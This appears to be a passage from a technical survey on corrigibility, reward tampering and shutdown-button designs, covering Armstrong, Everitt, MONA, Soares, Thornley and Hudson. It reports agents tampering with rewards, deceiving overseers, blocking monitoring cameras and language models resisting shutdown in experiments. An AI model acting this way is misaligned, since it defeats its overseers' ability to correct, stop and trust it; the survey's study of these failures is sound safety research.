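Armstrong illustrated this with a thought experiment from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which it should value. If it judges its later acts by its present, evenly divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 to it and three deaths are worth 1.5. The agent then chooses not to ask, because asking has an expected value of 1 and causing the deaths without asking has a value of 1.5.

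The agent can avoid this mistake by judging each later act by the values it will have at the time. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks. But suppose it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values remain evenly divided until it hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths.

Armstrong's solution resembles a property of Bayes' rule. Someone who updates by that rule cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower a probability on average. Armstrong required the same of the agent's probability that each goal is correct, and called this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already value only cakes.

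Keeping the average probability of each goal fixed doesn't stop an agent from gaining by avoiding evidence. Suppose its values are evenly divided between cakes and deaths. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts, so it expects a utility of 1.5. If someone then tells it that the right goal is whichever is harder to achieve, its expected utility falls to 1. The agent would therefore avoid hearing the message, even though it favours neither cakes nor deaths and the average probabilities stay at 0.5. To prevent this, Armstrong required the expected probability to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He admitted that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that meets this condition.

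### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), studied agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximise it. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with is, on average, the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that the agent can only gather evidence about it.

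Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and medicine gives a reward of 1 under the doctor's. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact the child cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. If each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability, the process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it. The chance of each career is the same whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents' answers differ, the choice of parent determines the career.

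An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

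Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, if the designer allows a large enough set of possible environments. Both processes lead to the same behaviour, but the counterpart may involve strange goals. In one counterpart for the child with independent parents, the reward when both parents would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So the theorem doesn't show that an unriggable learner pursues goals its designer would recognise.

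Unriggability prevents an agent from choosing a policy that is certain to earn less than some other policy by every reward function it might learn. A riggable process can lead to such a choice. For example, if asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. The paper proves that any riggable process would lead the agent to choose such a policy under some relabelling of its reward functions.

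The researchers then trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent valued the two careers equally. The researchers compared it with a counterfactual learner, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated her answer as correct.

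| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
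| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner gives up 0.4 to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it changes the goal. In the second, it avoids hearing an answer it already knows, for the same reason. Its beliefs are accurate, so giving it more facts about the parents would not help. An observer who assumed it had a fixed goal would wrongly think it was unsure what the parents would say.

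The counterfactual learner uses the same idea as the policy counterfactual for wristbands. In the paper's example of a reward written in an envelope, the agent can only discover what someone wrote an hour ago, but it can write its own reward in an envelope that the designer will open in an hour. If the agent's goal is the reward that someone would have written had the agent not been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

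This protection reduces people's later control over the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To fix the process in advance, the designer has to decide which answers should count and even define what "asking a parent" means.

### Tampering with the reward

An agent may also interfere with the program that calculates its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for incentives to do this by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The designer can therefore rule out an incentive if there is no such path, but finding one shows only that the incentive is possible.

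In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach the program's settings. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward program, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.

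A third agent also uses its present program but plans as if that program will never change, which is the same false belief that the corrective payments imitate. It neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues showed that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward program if the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward depends on the state of the world rather than on the program's later settings.

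They also examined agents that learn an uninfluenceable goal. Under similar assumptions, these agents want to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. That can still be dangerous, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user. A counterfactual learner may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

Preventing an agent from changing its reward program doesn't protect the program's inputs. An agent that earns points for diamonds it can see might stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs rather than from what it sees. An agent that put the pictures there can know it hasn't collected any diamonds, so the pictures needn't raise its reward. This works only if the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

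Research from 2025 and 2026 has added proofs and experiments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a reward maximiser that can rewire its reward will do so if the rewired reward exceeds every genuine one. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result. If one action always produces the highest measured reward, 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, that action earns at least 1 − r more on average than honest work.

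An experiment tested this by training two small language models that graded their own work. On summaries, the grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't affect the reward. The 0.55 reflects the models' overconfidence, which resembles a false belief, and the other 0.37 came from rewarding high grades. On arithmetic and on judging the tone of film reviews, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grade didn't affect the reward.

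Two experiments from November 2026 show that tampering can largely replace the intended task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents had an internal reward for keeping a need satisfied. They solved a puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they could also tamper with that reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents with an internal reward discovered by automated search succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they could reset the reward signal.

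One way to reduce such incentives is to make the agent ignore later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only the reward for their next step, which included an overseer's judgement of how useful that step would be later. An agent that gives later rewards no weight acts as if it believed the task would end after the next step. The researchers proved that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

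In one of their tests, an agent can block the camera monitoring it and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training produced this behaviour 91.5% of the time. With an ideal overseer, MONA reduced the figure to zero, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one in short training runs, the best agent never blocked the camera to cheat but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The overseer must also judge plans before seeing their results. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents could again learn to cheat over several steps when approval depended on outcomes, because the agents could influence those outcomes.

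Tampering can also last beyond a single task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite the code around them, including the code that evaluates their work. Later versions inherit these changes, so the damage can accumulate.

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards that goal. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and tested whether each copy would break a promise to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% if it believed the grader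 rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward.

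## A worked case: an agent made indifferent to its shutdown button

Utility indifference, the method that removed the delivery system's incentive to close the bridge, began as a proposal for controlling a dangerous AI. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a detonator, ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI system at the first sign that it was turning against people. Before turning against people, a very capable system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably leave them alone, since a plan without that step is simpler and more likely to work.

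### The detonator

A designer could try to make an explosion worth exactly as much to the system as a successful rebellion. That would require knowing what a rebellion was worth to it, and a designer who knew that could simply lower the value. Armstrong instead put a random event X inside the detonator, such as a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X = 1, which is almost certain, and fail if X = 0. The designer changes utility only in worlds where X = 1. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, and write U₁ for their average utility if X = 1 and U₀ for their average utility if X = 0. In each world with X = 1, the designer replaces the utility u with

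u − U₁ + U₀

This makes the two results equally good on average, as the constant did for the delivery system. Armstrong proved that the system's decisions before the measurement no longer depend on the probability that X = 1.

The system can now value any plan by looking only at what happens if the explosives fail. It plans the same way as a system that has the old utility function but is certain the explosives will fail. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement partly because the probability of its outcome stays constant. If the system could work out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, calculating U₀ would require dividing by zero.

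In the forum discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter suggested giving the worlds with X = 1 a probability of zero and rescaling the rest. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, since his changed system would act as if it were certain of X = 0. But his system would still know that the explosives were almost sure to work. He worried that a system with the false belief might deduce that people had tampered with its probabilities. That system would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might try to change those probabilities itself.

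Armstrong had hoped that an indifferent system would rebel openly, so that people could blow it up. The commenter then used the imitated belief to predict that the system would hold back. Even if it was certain the explosives would fail, it would still have to deal with other countermeasures, such as a call to the power plant, so it would seem cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference, though people might gain some time while the system dealt with everything else.

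### Adding a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, replaces the detonator with a shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, S, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine these so that the agent shuts down if they press the button and has no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should also ensure that any agents it builds obey the button, and otherwise it should maximise N.

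The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and assigns a fixed value to shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's ordinary plan is worth 10 by N, and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the plan's value from 10 to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. If shutting down is worth 0, the ordinary plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception has one of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives them.

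Too high a payment gives the agent a reason to cause a press, just as the constant gave the delivery system a reason to report faults. Soares and colleagues proved that a low enough payment always makes it worth giving something up to prevent a press, and that a high enough payment always makes it worthwhile to cause one. A payment of 10 would remove both incentives here, but the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

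The researchers therefore used a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a. The combined utility U equals N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does. Writing E for an expected value,

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

This adds what the agent would have expected to get without a press and subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent has already taken its first action when it decides whether to shut down, so f(a) is the same whatever it does next. The agent therefore follows S and shuts down, which is Theorem 3 of the paper.

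Before the agent sees the button, the correction cancels the S term in its expected utility if somebody presses, leaving

E[U | press; a] = E[N | no press; a]

The agent expects the same amount if nobody presses, so the probability of a press drops out of the total:

E[U; a] = E[N | no press; a]

This is the key step in proving that the agent won't accept any loss on this measure to change the probability of a press (Theorem 4). In the example, the ordinary plan is now worth 10, while deceiving the programmers is worth 9. Theorem 5 follows from the same equation. Until the agent sees the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and believes that nobody will press it.

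In the conversion formula, a press has a weight of zero and a bonus that depends on the agent's action. With a constant bonus, changing the agent's goals was no longer equivalent to giving it a false belief once the agent could influence the event. Here the bonus cancels the effect of that influence, so the equivalence holds even though a press is riggable.

### Machines that ignore the button

An agent with this utility function won't give up any value under N to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a feature that stops the machines when somebody presses the shutdown button would lower the project's value under N from 100 to 99.99. The agent leaves the feature out, even though a press would then leave the machines running, with a value under S of −1,000 instead of 0.

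This follows from the correction. Without the feature, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 to the agent. With the feature, f is 99.99 and a press is worth 99.99. The correction therefore compensates the agent for the harm the machines would do. In general, the agent prefers any gain by N, however small, to avoiding any loss by S, however large (Theorem 6).

An agent that really held the imitated belief would behave the same way, since it would see no point in connecting new machines to a button it was certain nobody would ever press. Soares and colleagues doubted that they could easily fix this, because an agent cannot act exactly like a maximiser of N and also use resources on something N doesn't value. They also didn't want the agent to put preserving its ability to shut down above everything else, because it might then waste resources repeatedly checking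 that it still could.

### The coin and the arm

The agent may also arrange for its own button to be pressed. In the paper's example, the agent watches a coin toss, and N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press; a] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

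This result depends on what the agent acts as if it believed. An agent might think that the button works but that nothing will press it. If it also knows that the arm will press the button on tails, it has to conclude that the coin will land heads. An agent that thinks someone has disconnected the button would still expect the arm to press it half the time, so its belief about the coin wouldn't change. The table shows how each agent would value four acts, with 1 subtracted for building or removing an arm.

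| Act | Certain that nothing will press the button | Certain that the button is disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 9 | 4 |
| Leave in place an arm that presses on heads | 0 | 5 |
| Remove the arm that presses on heads | 4 | 4 |

The correction f produces the values in the middle column because it uses the expected value of N given that no press occurs. If we instead suppose a disconnection, the coin's chances stay the same and a press has no effect.

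Soares and colleagues compared their agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks each act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The researchers suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to later work.

The coin and the small arm are harmless, but the same reasoning applies to any gamble, however unlikely the agent is to win. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it does worse than expected, so that people press the button for it. If it knew that people would shut it down after an event that scores very highly under N, it would have a reason to manipulate them into leaving it on.

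### A signal that might fail

In the 2010 discussion, a commenter raised a similar objection to Armstrong's detonator. Suppose an agent can play a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 99, which is worth 0 on average. If it arranges to die unless it wins, and death is worth as much to it as survival, the plan seems to be worth 99. Armstrong answered that his method compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement in the detonator. By then the agent has already lost the lottery, so an explosion is worth only as much to it as a misfire after that loss. The commenter accepted this.

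A shutdown button can have the same protection if its signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The agent switches to S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. A correction makes this case worth as much, on average, as a press whose signal fails. The expected utility of action a is then

P(no press; a) · E[N | no press; a] + P(press; a) · E[N | press, signal fails; a]

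This agent uses accurate probabilities of a press but acts as if the signal were certain to fail. It gains nothing from using the arm, because it would expect 0 after tails with or without a press. The trick works again only if the agent can influence the wire. It could then make sure that somebody presses the button and that the signal fails only if the agent wins a lottery, and it would act as if it were certain to win.

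Soares and colleagues noted that Armstrong's version still makes agents act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles. Suppose the wire fails once in a million times and the agent can't influence it. The agent can have somebody press the button and bet a businessperson that the signal won't get through. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if it doesn't, the businessperson pays the agent ten times as much. The agent is certain to win according to its effective probabilities, so it makes the bet and almost certainly loses everything.

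*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes another odd effect. An agent that plans for a failed signal also plans for how people will react to the failure. They may panic, press the button again or try to shut the agent down some other way, so it prepares for a very unusual situation.

The same post proposes a repair based on what people would have chosen if the agent had done nothing. In its example, people will choose one of two goals for the agent, u or v, with equal probability. The agent has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the agent leaves people alone, its expected value is 0.1 if they choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, for an average of 0.325.

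The system can instead make people choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Under ordinary indifference, this plan is worth 1, because u always reaches 1 when people choose it. Under the repair, the system judges each world by the goal people would have chosen without its interference. The plan is worth only 0.3, because the system would sometimes win the lottery and spend the money on u when people would have chosen v.

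Like the policy counterfactual for wristbands, this repair gives the system no particular reason to preserve people's ability to choose. One commenter expected the system to ignore the shutdown signal in some cases, and gave the example of a system that shuts down only if people would have shut it down had it done nothing.

### Paying for a planned change of goal

The correction that the concert robot received when it switched from its door reward to its bar reward follows a general formula. Suppose an agent has reward function R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its designers want to give it reward function R₁ and policy π₁. According to *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, the corrective reward at the moment of change is

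V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of its expected reward. If the agent expects 12 from its present goal and 8 from the new one, the designers pay it 4. If it expects 15 from the new one, they deduct 3. The correction f(a) has the same form, with N in place of the present goal and S in place of the new one.

Designers may not need a corrective reward for an ordinary interruption if the agent is an off-policy learner. Such a learner estimates how much reward the best policy would get, even while it follows another one. An interruption changes the agent's policy but not its reward function. The learner's estimates don't depend on the policy it follows, so the two values in the formula are equal and the corrective reward is zero. The learner also behaves like an agent with a false belief, because it calculates its estimates as if nobody will interrupt it again.

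### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. How each agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and each theorem adds further conditions. The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

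By the Second Theorem, such an agent can rarely avoid both preferences. Suppose an agent prefers to discover more facts, can discover between zero and five, and can have either a short or a long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal, it can find the two lives equal in at most six of those pairs and must prefer one life in each of the others. By the Third Theorem, an agent willing to give up something now to gain more later will sometimes make sacrifices to prevent or cause a press. More patient agents will sacrifice more.

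A designer who wants an agent to leave the button alone must therefore make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley points out that agents with Armstrong's correction do this because their preferences between two options depend on what else is available. Thornley instead proposes giving up completeness.

### Acting as if the time of shutdown were out of reach

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that has preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. A life ends when the agent shuts down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a training method that gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of life. Simple agents trained this way chose randomly between lengths, which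 is what Thornley means by lacking a preference.

An agent like this won't pay to change its chances of living longer, just as someone with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. With some further conditions, Thornley proved that the agent compares acts by adding up their expected utilities for each length of life, without multiplying by how likely each length is. If only two lengths are possible, the total for act f is

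EU(f | short life) + EU(f | long life)

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows people to shut it down, it has a 0.9 chance of a short life, in which it makes one paperclip, and a 0.1 chance of a long life, in which it makes three. If it resists, it has a 0.1 chance of a short life, in which it makes none, and a 0.9 chance of a long life, in which it makes two. An expected utility maximiser resists, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Thornley's agent adds up the paperclips from the two lives without weighting them by probability, so it allows the shutdown, because 1 + 3 is more than 0 + 2.

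Thornley compares this to being certain that nothing you do can affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would still make long-term plans, but you wouldn't try to avoid death. The agent can think some lengths are more likely than others. If a dollar in a short life counts half as much as a dollar in a long one, the agent acts as if a short life were half as likely. These factors work like the weights in the conversion formula, except that they apply to probabilities that stay the same whatever the agent does.

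Thornley thinks it is better for an agent to imitate this belief than to act as if it will never shut down, as Armstrong's agents and a similar agent that Holtman proposed in 2020 do. Those agents will invest for the distant future even if people are very likely to shut them down before the investment pays off. Thornley also objects that they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues had written that Armstrong's own version avoids this problem. But S doesn't appear in the formula for an agent that acts as if the signal will fail, so at least that agent has no reason to keep the button working.

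Thornley's agent also makes mistakes that follow from its imitated belief. Suppose it can earn a dollar honestly, with a 1% chance that people will shut it down afterwards, or steal two dollars, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it isn't shut down, it will earn another hundred dollars whichever it chose. Its owner can expect 100 dollars from honest work and 3 from theft. The agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to value honesty.

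It may also manage the news, as the agent with the arm did. In one example, an agent has two dollars and will soon see the result of a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent will earn nothing more and have a long life. If it goes well, the agent has a 20% chance of a long life, in which it will earn three more dollars, and otherwise its life will be short. The agent can build a robot that raises its chance of a long life after a good toss from 20% to 80%.

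Without the robot, the agent expects 2.50 dollars from a long life. With the robot, it expects 3.33 dollars, because a larger share of its long lives follow good luck. It expects 2 dollars from a short life in either case, so it builds the robot. Someone who really thought the length of their life was beyond their control would see the robot as useless. The agent acts as if building the robot raised the chance of good luck in a long life from 1/6 to 4/9.

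Thornley notes that this can happen even if the agent follows causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, because the agent conditions on how long it lives, not on its own choice. It gains nothing by resisting after the toss, so it manages the news only if it can commit itself beforehand. Thornley expects the problem to be small in practice because commitments use up resources, and people can increase the amount required.

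Resisting people and surviving can also be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks surviving this way would show it can make ten paperclips, rather than two, in a long life. Its total for resisting rises to 0 + 10, which beats 1 + 3. Thornley answers that surviving after barely resisting would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises its chance of a long life by 0.0001.

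### Giving an agent the power to refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Thornley's agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Hudson's alternative lets an agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, but rewards it for accepting. In a grid world, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can also take a detour to a button that disables such requests. The agent takes the detour if the designer forbids refusals, and goes back to trigger more requests if the designer rewards it for accepting them.

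Hudson's method rewards each action with the value the agent would have expected, under its original goal, from taking that action and refusing every request. Going straight to the target earns the most, because the detour wastes time and the agent could have refused anyway. A small bonus for accepting requests makes accepting them better than refusing. The agent considers only its next reward, so it has no reason to protect its present goal.

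This agent chooses where to go as if no request could take effect, which is close to believing that someone has disconnected the button. It wouldn't build the arm, because after tails it would imagine refusing the arm's request and still getting nothing. Hudson proved that the method doesn't reduce performance on the original goal before the first request. But the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and the agent may start a year-long project even if people will probably shut it down tomorrow. The basic method also gives the agent no reason to make new agents accept requests, so Hudson adds an extension that gives it one.

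### Proposals that imitate no belief about the button

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent several utility functions in strict order of priority, with the task last. The agent improves at the task only in ways that leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. A belief about the button cannot reproduce this behavior, because the agent would give up any amount of success at the task to satisfy a higher priority. The paper also proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people, or the reverse.

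*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in an agent's preferences, as in Thornley's proposal, with priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the agent's task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) questions whether designers need such measures and argues that the proposed solutions reduce performance too much. An agent that cares about human welfare, among other things, might not resist shutdown if continuing would lead to a catastrophe. Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence is limited. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models,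 o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time.

Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. None of these tasks could have caused serious harm, so Thorstad doesn't think the results show that models would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

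Thorstad compares an agent that accepts shutdown to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it if its owner asks. An AI system with preferences like these would not need a false belief about whether people will ask it to stop. As with the system that stops when an operator objects, the request reverses the system's preference, and a false belief cannot reproduce that change.

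## Testing what the agent does when the disbelieved event happens

An agent that acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button may still see somebody press it. Until then, it makes the same choices as an agent that assigns zero probability to a press. Whether the two agents still act the same way afterwards depends on whether they can doubt what they have seen.

### Zero probability and zero weight

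Suppose the delivery system can no longer influence the bridge, which is closed one day in five. A camera shows whether the bridge is open, but one day in a thousand it breaks and shows a closed bridge whether or not it is open. Today it shows a closed bridge. One version of the system assigns zero probability to a closure, while another has accurate beliefs but gives zero weight to closed days.

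The version with the false belief can explain the picture only by concluding that the camera is broken, so it sends its trucks to the bridge. The version with accurate beliefs calculates a 99.6% probability that the bridge is closed. But its choices affect its utility only in the other 0.4% of cases, where the camera is broken, so it sends its trucks to the bridge too. Both versions would also send a technician to repair the camera, although the one with accurate beliefs expects the technician to find nothing wrong.

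The two versions differ if the technician reports that the camera works and both are certain the report is correct. The version with the false belief must then divide zero by zero to apply Bayes' rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that only answers questions, points out that any answer would satisfy the training objective in this case. A hidden process inside the system could then choose answers that influence people.

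Mathematicians can define probabilities for such cases directly, using Popper functions. But Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, argues that the ordinary probabilities have no logical connection with these extra ones. We can take the values for impossible events from one Popper function and combine them with the rest of another. The designer would therefore have to decide separately what the system should believe after each report it had thought impossible.

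The version with zero weight knows the bridge is closed and can still forecast the traffic. But every act now gets the same score, so its goal doesn't determine which one it chooses. It might keep the trucks at the depot or send them to the closed bridge, depending on how its program breaks ties.

Soares and colleagues filled this gap by giving their agent a shutdown utility function to follow after the button is pressed. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which this kind of agent follows a shutdown instruction, including that it gives every possible instruction a positive probability. An agent can therefore give a press zero weight and still obey it, but giving it zero probability doesn't guarantee a sensible response.

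The designer could also use a small positive weight. With a weight of 0.001 on closed days, the products after the picture are 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 for a closed bridge and 0.0008 for an open one, so the effective probability of a closure is 0.2. That probability rises to one once the technician rules out a fault, and the system then plans for a closed bridge as an unchanged system would. But before the system knows whether the bridge is closed, it would still accept a loss of 999 on closed days to gain 1 on equally likely open days.

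### The president who could not have been shot

An agent that is certain of something false will look for other explanations of the evidence against it, which can be good reasoning given its starting beliefs. *When Rituals Fail* discusses the psychologist Samuel Gershman's proposal about people who believe a ritual brings rain. When no rain comes, they may conclude that someone in the community broke a taboo.

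Suppose people performing a rain ritual think it has a 0.99 chance of working and that there is a 0.1 chance someone has broken a taboo, which always ruins the ritual. If the ritual is useless, the chance of rain is 0.5. The probability that the ritual works but a broken taboo leaves the day dry is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, while the probability that the ritual is useless and the day is dry is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After a dry day, Bayes' rule therefore leaves them about 95% sure that the ritual works. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* gives the same explanation for people who kept believing that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged after courts had repeatedly dismissed lawsuits.

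Armstrong's extreme example is an agent that assigns zero probability to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it would have decided that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and the body belonged to a twin or an actor. It would even have suspected rival conspiracy theorists, since they all agree that somebody killed the president.

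But its investigations would keep failing. The agent would stop expecting anyone to confess and would start expecting each new piece of evidence to point to an assassination, because conspirators this thorough would stay thorough. Eventually a miracle would seem more likely to the agent than a perfect conspiracy. It might suppose, for example, that Lee Harvey Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes.

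For example, suppose the agent first thinks a conspiracy is a billion times more likely than a miracle, and each investigation would have a 50% chance of exposing a conspiracy if there were one. Every investigation that finds nothing halves the odds of a conspiracy. After thirty investigations the two explanations are about equally likely, and after forty the miracle is about a thousand times more likely. The agent's probability that the next investigation will expose a conspiracy falls from about 50% at the start to about 24% after thirty investigations and less than 0.05% after forty.

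If the agent looks for other miracles and finds none, it will conclude that a single miracle happened and left no trace. It will then make almost the same forecasts as someone who believes the standard story, so the false belief no longer controls what it does.

An agent that gives the assassination zero weight would know from the start that Kennedy was dead. But its weighted goals and the matching false belief stay in proportion as evidence arrives, so its choices would go through the same stages as those of an agent with the false belief. It would spend money on exposing a conspiracy that it thought almost certainly didn't exist, and later give up. A designer who hopes to control an agent indefinitely with one false fact has this problem with either method.

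### Changing the future but not the past

Armstrong called the miracle in this story a scrambling point. Two different pasts, one with an assassination and one without, lead to the same future, in which everything looks as if somebody shot the president. The false belief changes the agent's view of the past but hardly affects what it expects to see next.

If an agent acts as if a message will never arrive, its designer usually wants it to prepare for a future without the message but keep an accurate view of everything that has already happened. Let X be the event the agent treats as certain (here, that the message never arrives), B any earlier event and A any later one. Armstrong wanted P(B | X) to be close to P(B), while P(A | X) could differ from P(A) by any amount.

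Most events don't meet this condition. If messages usually go missing because the sender is ill, an agent that acts as if no message will arrive will also act as if the sender were ill. A random device avoids this problem, provided the agent can't predict its result from anything earlier. Armstrong's designs rely on quantum measurements and noisy wires for this reason.

### A signal through a noisy gas

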